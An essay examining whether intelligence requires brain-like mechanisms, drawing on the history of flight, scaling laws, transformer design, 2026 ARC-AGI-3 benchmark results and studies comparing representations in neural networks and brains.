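Kokotajlo compares arguments about the brain to those a skeptic might have made about flight in the late 1800s. His imagined skeptic points out that birds flap their wings while flying machines have fixed ones, that nobody knows how birds soar or keep their balance, and that evolution took billions of generations to produce them. These points were all reasonable, but engineers still built airplanes a few years later.

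Kokotajlo guessed that the main obstacle to powered flight had been building an engine with enough power for its weight. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for historical engines, which showed that powered flight arrived at about the time when engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Kokotajlo infers that insight and experiment determined who invented the airplane but not in which decade. He suggests that the size of a network and the length of its training may play the same part in AI as the power-to-weight ratio of engines did in flight, with a human brain and a human lifetime as a rough milestone.

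The Wright brothers' rival Samuel Langley shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. Langley's engine had about four times the power of theirs for a roughly similar weight, but it couldn't make up for a poor design, and his aircraft fell into the Potomac River nine days before they flew in December 1903. Kokotajlo accepts this and claims only that more power makes a working design easier to find. Without the Wrights, someone else would probably have found one before long, which supports his point about decades.

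As an example of an easy design, he proposed that with engines a hundred times better, anyone could build a simple craft with rotors and a low center of gravity. Readers told him that a low center of gravity doesn't stabilize such a craft, and he conceded the mistake. His broader point may still hold, but even with plenty of power, a builder would have to know something about stability or be able to tolerate many crashes.

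One reader suggested nuclear fusion as a counterexample. Stars prove that fusion can release energy, and physicists know it requires high temperature, high pressure and a way to control the hot gas. But after more than seventy years of work, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. So knowing that something is possible and which variables matter doesn't guarantee quick success. Kokotajlo himself calls flight weak evidence and would like someone to study more cases of engineers trying to build something with a counterpart in nature.

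Another reader objected that flight evolved several times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once, so the comparison may make intelligence look too easy. Kokotajlo replied that intelligence is a bundle of abilities, such as memory, imitation and learning from few examples, and that nearly every one of them has evolved many times. Dolphins, for instance, can learn new games in minutes. Some species may have inherited these abilities from common ancestors, which would reduce the number of times they evolved independently. If intelligence is such a bundle, Kokotajlo's own view is also less likely, since a simple network may not acquire many separate abilities just by getting larger.

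People who think AI should resemble the brain use the same history. *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* points out that the Wright brothers studied birds at length, helped develop simple models of lift, tested them in wind tunnels and built gliders based on the results. Wilbur Wright got the idea of twisting the wings for balance partly from watching birds. An airplane is much more like a bird than a blimp is.

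But the blimp is a second way to stay in the air. It floats because it is lighter than the air it displaces. No bird flies that way, and people were traveling by balloon 120 years before the first airplane. So far, though, only winged aircraft have carried hundreds of people across an ocean in a few hours. The example supports studying birds and also shows that a method no flying animal uses can work first.

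Whether an airplane is bird-like depends on the level of description. A flapping wing provides both lift and forward thrust, while an airplane gets lift from its wings and thrust from its engines. Both stay up by pushing air downward, and engineers can calculate the lift of a wing in steady flight with the same formula for either:

L = ½ρv²SC

Here ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, S is the area of the wing, and C is a number that depends mainly on the wing's shape and angle. The formula has no term for feathers, bones or muscle. It also shows that speed can substitute for wing area. A machine that flies twice as fast gets the same lift from a quarter of the wing area, so a designer with a powerful engine can use much smaller wings for a given weight. Knowledge like this lets an engineer decide which features of a bird to keep.

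The Wright brothers needed a rough formula and reliable measurements to build a working airplane, but not a complete theory of lift. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, so they built a wind tunnel, measured the lift of many small model wings and used the results to design a better glider. Over the next two decades, other researchers worked out most of the theory that explains how a wing's shape produces lift.

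### What would play the part of aerodynamics

A comparable theory of intelligence would have to apply to both brains and machines. It would use a few measurable quantities to predict what a system can learn, how much experience it needs and which tasks it can then do. It would also predict how much of one quantity can make up for a lack of another. We could then work out whether an intelligent machine needs recurrence, a body or a certain learning rule, as a plane needs wings, or can do without it, as a plane does without feathers.

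Computer scientists have several partial theories:

- Turing's theory of computation shows that a general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough memory and time. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence requires living neurons, but it says nothing about which programs are intelligent or affordable.
- Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which considers every computable hypothesis about its world and favors the simpler ones. No real computer can run it, so it describes a goal without telling anyone how to approach it.
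- The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. A successful learner must therefore have built-in assumptions that suit its world. The theorems don't say which assumptions those are, or whether only brains have them.

Scaling laws come closer to what the Wright brothers had. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their errors in predicting text:

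Error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable connections in the network, D is the amount of training text, and E, A and B are constants. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. Doubling the network reduces the second term by about 21 percent, and doubling the text reduces the third by about 18 percent. Like the lift formula, this lets an engineer trade one quantity for another, which helps in planning how to spend a budget.

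The formula is more like a table of wind-tunnel measurements than a theory of aerodynamics. Hoffmann's team measured its constants for one family of networks and one kind of data, so it can't predict how well a crow's pallium or a very different machine would do. It also predicts errors on text, and nobody has a reliable way to infer from those errors which jobs a system will be able to do. Low error might be enough for AGI, or a system with low error might still lack something essential.

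According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The human brain may not be such a great model* (2020), researchers wanted principles that hold "both in tissue and in silicon" but had "a muddle of details". They now have many more details, and better measurements of some machines, but still no theory that covers both brains and machines. An engineer who wants to know whether intelligence needs some feature of the brain therefore has to build a system without it and see what the system can do. Moravec recommended much the same in 1980. He compared AI research to evolution because people try different approaches and keep the ones that succeed, and he thought the question to ask of any program was "how well does it work?"

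## Ask whether present AI systems count as another case

Large language models are the biggest experiment of this kind so far. Engineers built them without many of the brain's features, and they now do much work that only people could do a few years ago. If one of them became an AGI, it would refute any version of the single-path claim that requires a feature the model lacks. It is harder to say whether the model would also be an independent case, because people designed it and wrote most of what it learned from.

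### A language model beside a brain

Researchers at Google published the transformer design in 2017. Companies no longer describe their newest language models in full, but these models are probably still transformers. The table compares a typical transformer with a human brain.

| Feature | Human brain | Transformer language model |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Living cells that send electrical pulses | Numbers that a chip computes from weighted sums |
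| Attention | Concentrates on a few things at a time | Weighs thousands of words at once |
| Learning rule | Not known in detail | Gradient descent |
| After training | Connections keep changing for life | Weights stay fixed |
| Memory | Keeps selected experiences in its connections | Uses the text in front of it and any notes that software saves |
| Body | Senses and moves one | Usually none, though it can operate software |
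| Power | About 20 watts | A share of a data center |
| Words of experience | Under 100 million by age 12 | More than 10 trillion |

A unit in a transformer multiplies each input by an adjustable number called a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function. Real neurons are more complicated. In 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network five to eight layers deep to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron.

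Attention determines how much each earlier word affects the processing of the current one. The share that word i gets is

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

where sᵢ is a score for how relevant the word is, and the shares add up to 1. In "the crow hid the nut and later ate it", a model that is processing "it" might give "nut" a share of 80 percent and divide the rest among the other words.

Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* traces this method to the early 2010s. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wanted networks to concentrate on one piece of information and block out the rest, as people can. But backpropagation can't trace an error back through an abrupt change, such as ignoring a word completely, so Bengio and others let every word keep at least a small share of attention. The result does a similar job to attention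 in a brain by different means, so it passes the corkscrew test for a real difference.

Gradient descent is the rule that changes the weights. The model predicts the next word in a text, and backpropagation calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

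Developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which success at a task makes similar attempts more likely. When training ends, they fix the weights, whereas experience keeps changing the synapses in a brain. The model can still learn during a conversation, because all the text so far affects its next word.

A language model also needs far more words than a child. The organizers of BabyLM, a contest to train models on realistic amounts of text, estimated that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most 84 million by age 12. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is roughly 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many as the child has heard. The comparison slightly exaggerates the child's advantage, because a child also sees and handles things, and starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped.

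Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argues in *The space of minds* that another difference matters more. Animals evolved under pressure to survive and reproduce, while training shapes language models to imitate human text, complete tasks and please users. An animal that fails badly at one thing may die, so it has to be at least adequate at many. A model faces no comparable threat when it fails, so it can be excellent at mathematics and poor at something easier.

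### What the models can do

Some of the best evidence about new situations comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. People with no special experience can solve all of the games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how scoring worked at the launch in March 2026. The score for a level was

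(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. A model that took 100 actions where a good human player took 10 got only 1 percent, so it couldn't do well by trying everything.

No leading model reached 1 percent overall on ARC-AGI-3 in March. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still put GPT-5.5 at 0.43 percent. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16 percent for that model in July, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 percent for Astra in September. By December, the best comparable score was 81.2 percent, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

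Astra also has a much better-known score of 99.9 percent. The two scores come from different harnesses, which are the programs that connect a model to a test. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it has written. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps the hidden reasoning behind its earlier moves, and software condenses old material when the record gets too long.

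| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7 percent is from ARC Prize's *Results* and appears to be an adapter score, since the same list gives adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Fable leads in one column and comes third among these models in the other, so comparing scores across columns can easily mislead. When Astra came out, many people compared its 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent of an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra got 62.7 percent.

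Memory seems to account for most of the gap. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to none. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher when it kept its reasoning and condensed old text. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, regards settings like these as fair if they are general and any customer can use them. He objects to harnesses that contain knowledge about the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He has good reason to object, because with a harness that people had written for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

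The Standard harness is the right choice for comparing models with one another, but the adapter may be fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human players could remember their thoughts from earlier moves. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure, and still thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games with notes alone.

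Astra is far less efficient than human players with money, and almost certainly with energy. The Standard test cost $26,098. ARC-AGI-3 launched with 135 games, and the test didn't use the 25 public ones, which leaves at most 110 games and a cost of at least $237 per game. Human players earned about $12.78 for each game they tried, before bonuses. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a player's brain would have cost 0.067 cents per game. Astra's price covers much more than electricity, but if only 1 percent of it went to electricity at the same rate, Astra would have used over 3,000 times as much energy per game as a brain.

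Models can also solve nearly all the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a set of research mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent, and Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* gives 97.6, presumably the same result before rounding. These problems have known answers, but there are newer claims that models have helped solve open ones. In November 2026, thezvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The first version had 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. If the proof is right, it is hard to maintain that language models only repeat what people already know.

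The models are much less dependable in ordinary professional work. In a test on real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46 percent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves finished models. These are OpenAI's estimates of its own systems. Even a task that takes a day is much more structured than choosing a research question and pursuing it for a year.

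An independent test from July found similarly uneven performance. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In a game with common mechanics, Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks this pattern fits a model that had trained on similar games. Newer models may do better, but the result is a reason not to treat one set of games as a measure of general ability. The ARC games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize is preparing a test of whether models can come up with new ideas and hopes to launch it in early 2027.

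### Models learn from what brains wrote

A civilization on another planet would have developed its intelligence independently of ours, but language models learn from human writing. If a model reasons much as people do, one likely explanation is that its training text contained countless examples of people reasoning. This leaves it with almost no independence from human intelligence at the level of function. We therefore shouldn't count language models alongside crows and octopuses as separate origins of intelligence, and they provide almost no evidence about how easily intelligence could arise in a world without brains.

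Training on human text reduces a model's independence much less at the level of circuits and learning algorithms. The text records what people thought but not the wiring that let them think it. Engineers supplied the attention mechanism and gradient descent, and the model would use both whatever text it was trained on. People also get most of their knowledge from other people, and nobody regards a student's brain as a copy of the teacher's. If a transformer became an AGI, a defender of the single-path claim could still say that brains had to come first. That may well be true, but it wouldn't restrict engineers, because human brains and the text they produced already exist.

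Humans are the only animals known to build recursive sentences, so it seemed possible that doing so might require a layered cortex. Language models build them without any cortex, so one evidently isn't necessary for learning and using language. But the models learned from humans, as children do, so a cortex may still have been necessary for inventing language.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks depending on human text is a mistake. He wants machines to learn from their own experience, as animals do, and thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost done. One example in his favor is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that was trained without human games of Go and beat AlphaGo, which had started from human games. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) replies that Go is too simple and closed to show that this approach would work in the real world.

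Karpathy also doubts that animals learn from scratch. A baby zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which it couldn't do if it had to start by twitching its muscles at random. Most of that ability evolved and is encoded in the zebra's DNA. Engineers aren't going to rerun evolution for a machine, but the internet has plenty of text, so they use that to give a network a useful starting point. Karpathy calls this first stage of training "our crappy evolution".

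A system that learned only in simulated worlds, or from problems it generated itself, would settle the question if it matched language models across many kinds of work. Researchers have taken small steps in that direction. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million adjustable numbers, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles. But people designed the puzzles, and solving them is far from doing most intellectual work. If all attempts to build such a system failed at every affordable size, human culture would seem necessary for high intelligence, as it may have been for humans.

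### Engineers borrowed from brains

Artificial networks also owe part of their design to brains. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as simple logical units. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron learned by adjusting the connections between such units. Kunihiko Fukushima based his 1980 image-recognition network on findings about the visual cortex of cats, and Bengio had human concentration in mind when he worked on attention.

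Brains and transformers both consist of many simple units with adjustable connections, but engineers took that idea from brains. At this level the two cases are therefore mostly not independent, and the match is more like a homology than a convergence. It can't show that intelligence has to work this way. The materials are independent, since a chip contains no living cells. The learning algorithm is largely independent too, since the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy described gradient descent in 1847, some forty years before anatomists had good evidence that brains consist of separate neurons. The circuit plan of a transformer is also mostly an engineering invention, apart from the general idea of attention.

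Ideas have also traveled from computer science to brain science. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, holds that specialized parts of the brain compete to put information into a shared workspace, where all the other parts can use it. Scientific American traces the theory back to Pandemonium, an image-recognition program from the 1950s. Ryota Kanai and colleagues found the hallmarks of a global workspace in Perceiver, a DeepMind model that nobody had designed to have one. Given the theory's origin, this apparent convergence between a machine and a brain may partly be a resemblance between two pieces of computer science.

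Borrowing, like shared ancestry, weakens the evidence from similarities much more than the evidence from differences. An AGI with artificial neurons would still be evidence that intelligence doesn't need a layered cortex, but not evidence against the claim that it requires a network of simple units.

Testing that claim requires a capable system without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes one, built by Case and Danger, that solves ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by searching for short programs to explain them. It scored 13.33 percent on the public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing for each. The winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25 percent on a private set. Case and Danger don't recommend giving up neural networks, and their program did better when combined with one. They also used ideas from cognitive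 science, including global workspace theory, so the design of a machine without artificial neurons can still be influenced by brains.

A system of this kind that matched language models across a broad range of work would show that networks are unnecessary. No such system exists yet, but that is only weak evidence that networks are necessary, because nearly all the money has gone into them.

### Present models may not be AGI

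A language model is a second route to AGI only if it reaches AGI, however different it is from a brain. Opinions differ on whether one already has. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived when the model Astra came out. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would later say AGI was created around that time, perhaps with that model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says it isn't claiming that Astra qualifies. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, prefers the term "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman at some things and unreliable at others.

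If AGI only means doing most intellectual work about as well as a capable person, the evidence is still mixed. A system that can help prove a famous theorem but completes only a third of its developer's day-long research tasks has not clearly met that standard. This objection does not affect the models' independence, but without that level of function they are not a counterexample.

Present AI systems can still be a counterexample at a lower threshold of intelligence. Crows are evidence about routes to considerable intelligence, although no crow does mathematics. Likewise, language models are evidence about routes to language, proof and learning new games, even if they never become AGI. They show that none of these abilities requires living neurons or a layered cortex.

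Predictions about the limits of AI models have quickly become outdated. *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025) quotes an interview in which Karpathy said that agents couldn't yet replace an employee and that fixing their deficits would take about a decade. He said coding agents hadn't helped with one of his own projects because they kept assuming he was doing things the usual way. A year later, the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 worth of agent computing a day, at list prices. Any model whose weights stay fixed still has one deficit that Karpathy named, the lack of continual learning.

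In a convincing test, a model would do a representative sample of jobs for several months, with the access and feedback that a new employee gets. Independent evaluators would compare its work with that of capable people, and nobody would fix its mistakes for it. Success would show that the model is an AGI, but failure would be evidence only against that model, unless later models kept failing at the same things despite more computing power and data.

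### Ghosts, planes and a possible dead end

Karpathy calls language models ghosts because they are imperfect replicas that training distills from human documents. He thinks the space of possible minds is large and that animals occupy one small part of it. Further training could gradually make the ghosts more like animals, he says, or they could become permanently different and still change the world, as planes did despite being unlike birds. He says that humanity has "muddled" them, so he isn't claiming that they are independent of us. He makes a good case that their design is different from that of animals, but he doesn't show that it can reach AGI.

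Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, still doesn't consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. According to Scientific American, he objects that models generating text and images have to get every word or pixel right, whereas intelligence depends on ignoring most detail. In a video of a car, the car's position and speed matter, but the ripples on a puddle usually don't. LeCun wants to train a network to keep only what matters, then put it into a larger system with a short-term memory and a "configurator" to coordinate the parts. The system would plan by predicting the results of different actions and choosing the best one.

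Astra's results count against part of LeCun's argument. It turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models and used them to plan, so a system descended from language models can evidently ignore detail when a game is simple enough. LeCun's example comes from the physical world, where there is far more detail to ignore. A language model that became an AGI would refute him. He would have a strong case if his design succeeded at work that language models kept failing at with similar resources. Even then, his machine would run on chips and have no cortex. It would resemble a brain in having a short-term memory and a coordinator, but most versions of the single-path claim require a much closer resemblance.

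Other people expect the difference between models and brains to shrink anyway, because developers keep adding memory, reinforcement learning and ways to learn during use. The difference in function is plainly shrinking, and the ARC results show how much memory can help. But a machine can have a brain's function without its mechanism. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place for research papers in the 2026 ARC competition by giving a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code. Brains keep only a small part of their experience and can't search it as text.

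Reinforcement learning is a doubtful example too. Thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* reports Karpathy's view that animals use it only for tasks that don't require intelligence. If he is right, training a model in mathematics by reinforcement makes it less like an animal. Some developers also divide their models into specialized networks, somewhat as a brain has specialized regions, but they do it mainly because smaller networks are cheaper to train and run.

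Continual learning would be a better test. Engineers could give two versions of the same model a job that lasts several months. One would keep updating its weights from experience, while the other would keep its weights fixed and rely on saved notes. If only the version with changing weights could do the job at any affordable size, that would be good evidence that AGI needs a feature found in every known brain. If the notes worked as well, engineers could leave that feature out.

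## Compare the solutions inside brains and artificial networks

A machine can lack many of the brain's mechanisms and still represent the world much as a brain does. This suggests a weaker version of the single-path claim, that intelligent systems may differ in design but will arrive at similar internal solutions. To test it, researchers present the same items to a brain and a network and compare the resulting patterns of activity.

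### How to measure similarity

Brains and artificial networks are difficult to compare because neurons and artificial units don't correspond one to one. A brain scanner may record activity at thousands of points and a network may have thousands of units, but nobody knows in advance which unit should match which point.

One way around this is to predict the brain's activity from the network's. Researchers scan people as they read several hundred sentences, run the same sentences through a language model, and look for weights that make this formula work at each point in the brain:

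predicted activity = w₁ × unit 1 + w₂ × unit 2 + …

Researchers fit the formula's weights on some of the sentences and test them on the rest. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and measured activity. The test sentences have to be new because a formula with as many weights as sentences can nearly always fit any brain activity perfectly on those sentences.

The other common method compares which items each system treats as alike. Researchers measure how different the patterns are for each pair of items, separately in the brain and the network, and then compare the two lists of distances. Here are some invented distances for three items:

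| Pair | Brain | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow and raven | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Crow and teapot | 8 | 11 | 7 |
| Raven and teapot | 7 | 9 | 9 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) often compares the order of the distances. Network A puts the pairs in the same order as the brain, so the rank correlation is 1, even though the distances differ. Network B swaps the order of the two larger distances, which lowers the correlation to 0.5.

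A nearest-neighbor score counts only how many items have the same nearest neighbor in a network as in the brain. The teapot's nearest neighbor is the raven in the brain and in Network A, but the crow in Network B. The two birds have the same nearest neighbors in Network B as in the brain, so Network B scores 2 out of 3.

That score is less impressive than it sounds. Each item has only two possible neighbors, so unrelated systems would agree half the time by chance. Any system that can tell birds from teapots will also probably put the crow near the raven, however it works inside.

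The methods can also give conflicting results. A weighted sum can use a few useful units and give the rest almost no weight, so a network may predict brain activity well even if most of its own activity has no counterpart in the brain.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), the best-known claim of convergence, proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things. Pictures and text are like two sets of shadows of the same events, and a network that learns enough from either should recover the same structure behind them.

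Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training objective and dataset. Models that did well on many visual tasks represented images in similar ways, while weaker models varied more. The team then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented as most similar belonged to pictures that the vision models also represented as most similar.

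"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different neural networks come to represent data in similar ways. First, fewer representations suit many tasks than suit one, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possibilities. If one representation in ten suited any given task, and the tasks were unrelated, only one in a thousand would suit three of them. Second, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. Third, networks tend to learn simple solutions, which narrows the range further.

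They also prove convergence for an idealized world. Some networks learn to judge whether two things tend to occur together. For such a network, the best measure of how similar a and b are is, apart from a constant,

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If red and orange appear together three times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 3, or about 1.1, and if they appear together only as often as by chance, it is zero. A network that learns from pictures and one that learns from text should arrive at the same numbers, provided that each picture and each sentence corresponds to exactly one event and loses no information about it. Real captions leave out a lot, so the proof doesn't cover them. But when Huh and colleagues tested the idea with colors, both images and text produced an arrangement roughly like the one people perceive.

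Their measured agreement between language and vision models rose with the models' ability but reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also mention that researchers often aim for humanlike systems and choose designs that run well on existing chips, which could make networks more alike even if other kinds of intelligence were possible.

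### What remains under stricter tests

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways that the usual scores exaggerate similarity. One affects measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall arrangement of all the items. If a network has many units and researchers test it on few items, the score can be high by chance. Larger networks have more units, so they can look more alike even if they have learned nothing in common.

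The other problem is selective reporting. Networks process information in layers, and nobody knows which layer of one network should match which layer of another, so researchers often try every pair and report the best. Deeper networks have more pairs to try, which means more chances of a lucky match. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs, and if unrelated layers pass a similarity threshold 5 percent of the time, about 38 pairs will pass by luck.

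Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the items, so that the picture of a crow might go with the caption for a teapot, and repeating the whole analysis many times, including the choice of the best layers. They find the score that shuffled data exceed only 5 percent of the time, call it τ, and calculate

corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

with anything below zero counted as zero. A score of 0.40 looks respectable, but if τ is 0.35, the corrected score is only 0.08.

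After this correction, the models' overall arrangements of items no longer became steadily more alike as the models improved. The correlation between a model's language ability and its CKA score with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by nearest neighbors instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly place the same items near each other, but don't become more alike in how far apart they place them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

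Even the agreement about neighbors may be mostly about broad categories. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that Huh's team looked for each item's ten nearest neighbors among only 1,024 items. In a set that small, a car's nearest neighbors may just be the other vehicles. With millions of items, the two kinds of model can find different matches that are both good, such as a car photographed from the same angle for a vision model and a caption about the same make of car for a language model.

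When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbors and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is less than one shared neighbor in a hundred, though still far above chance. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62. When the researchers used a much looser standard, counting the nearest 1 percent of items as neighbors, agreement between vision and language stayed stable.

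The link between ability and similarity also weakened. Recent language models that do better on tests of reasoning and knowledge didn't match the vision model more closely, although the original trend predicts they should. Longer captions improved the match, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, so details missing from the captions don't fully explain the difference. Each kind of model seems to arrange fine details consistently, but in its own way.

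Shared design and shared data could explain some of the agreement that remains. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with random weights and found a CKA score of 0.864, while trained models scored only 0.612. The paper attributes the agreement that remains after training to similar architectures and data. That goes a little too far, because trained networks could agree for new reasons even if their total score is lower. But the result does show that a high score alone is not evidence that networks have learned the same facts about the world.

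Training data can have a similar effect because most large models learn from overlapping parts of the web. If people post more photographs of ducks on ponds than of ducks on roofs, and write about them in the same proportions, vision and language models will both learn to associate ducks with ponds. That association depends partly on where ducks spend their time and partly on what people choose to post. Researchers could separate these two influences by training networks on data collected independently by different communities or different kinds of sensor.

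Researchers still disagree about how to describe the evidence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the results fit a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), whether two models count as alike depends on which relations among items they must share and how closely those relations must match. The weaker claim seems about right for vision and language networks, which both separate birds from teapots but often differ in which birds they represent as most alike.

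### Predicting brains from networks

In an early comparison from 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 language models could predict the brain activity of people reading or listening to language. For some of the recordings, the best models predicted nearly all the activity that could be predicted given the noise in the measurements. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better.

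*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) takes results like these to mean that the models correspond in at least some ways to the brain's language network, the regions that specialize in language. It adds that the correspondence isn't one to one. For example, language models learn to predict where a line of text will break, which isn't part of normal human language ability.

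In 2024, Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues found that artificial networks predicted brain activity better for sentences and images that different networks represented alike than for those they represented differently. We would expect this if networks and brains were approaching the same solution, though some items may be easier for every system to represent. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) extends the idea to single images, using disagreement among vision models to choose images that make vision and language models match more or less closely.

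*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports an experiment, which can show more than a correlation. Researchers trained models to predict brain activity poorly while still modeling language. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than comparison models that kept their ability to predict brain activity, so some of the information that predicts brain activity is also useful for language. But the training may have removed that information altogether, so the result doesn't show that a model must store it as a brain does.

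High prediction scores can also come from how researchers split the data and from simple features of the sentences. In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalyzed three datasets that Schrimpf's team had used. Brain activity changes slowly, so two sentences read one after the other produce similar recordings whatever they mean. If researchers split the sentences at random, many test sentences will have a close neighbor among those used for fitting. With such a split, a formula that used only the sentences' closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did. With a stricter split, sentence length, position in the passage and fixed word meanings explained most of what the language model had predicted in one of the datasets, leaving a much smaller match than the headline result suggested.

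*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a test from the Platonic hypothesis. If brains and networks are both approaching the same representation of reality, whatever makes networks better and more like each other should also make them more like brains. For a while, better vision models matched the brain better. But in 2023, Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that as networks became more accurate at naming objects in photographs, they became worse at predicting the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a region that monkeys and humans use to recognize objects. The networks increasingly relied on different parts of the image than the brain does.

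Abdulkadir Gokce and Schrimpf later reported (2025) that, across more than 600 vision models, larger models trained on more data kept getting closer to human and monkey behavior, but their match with neural activity leveled off. Language models seem to follow a similar course. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tracked models of eight sizes through training and found that their match with the brain's language network improved mostly as they learned linguistic rules. The models' knowledge and reasoning kept improving, but with less effect on the match. Once models predicted words better than people do, further improvement no longer came with a closer match.

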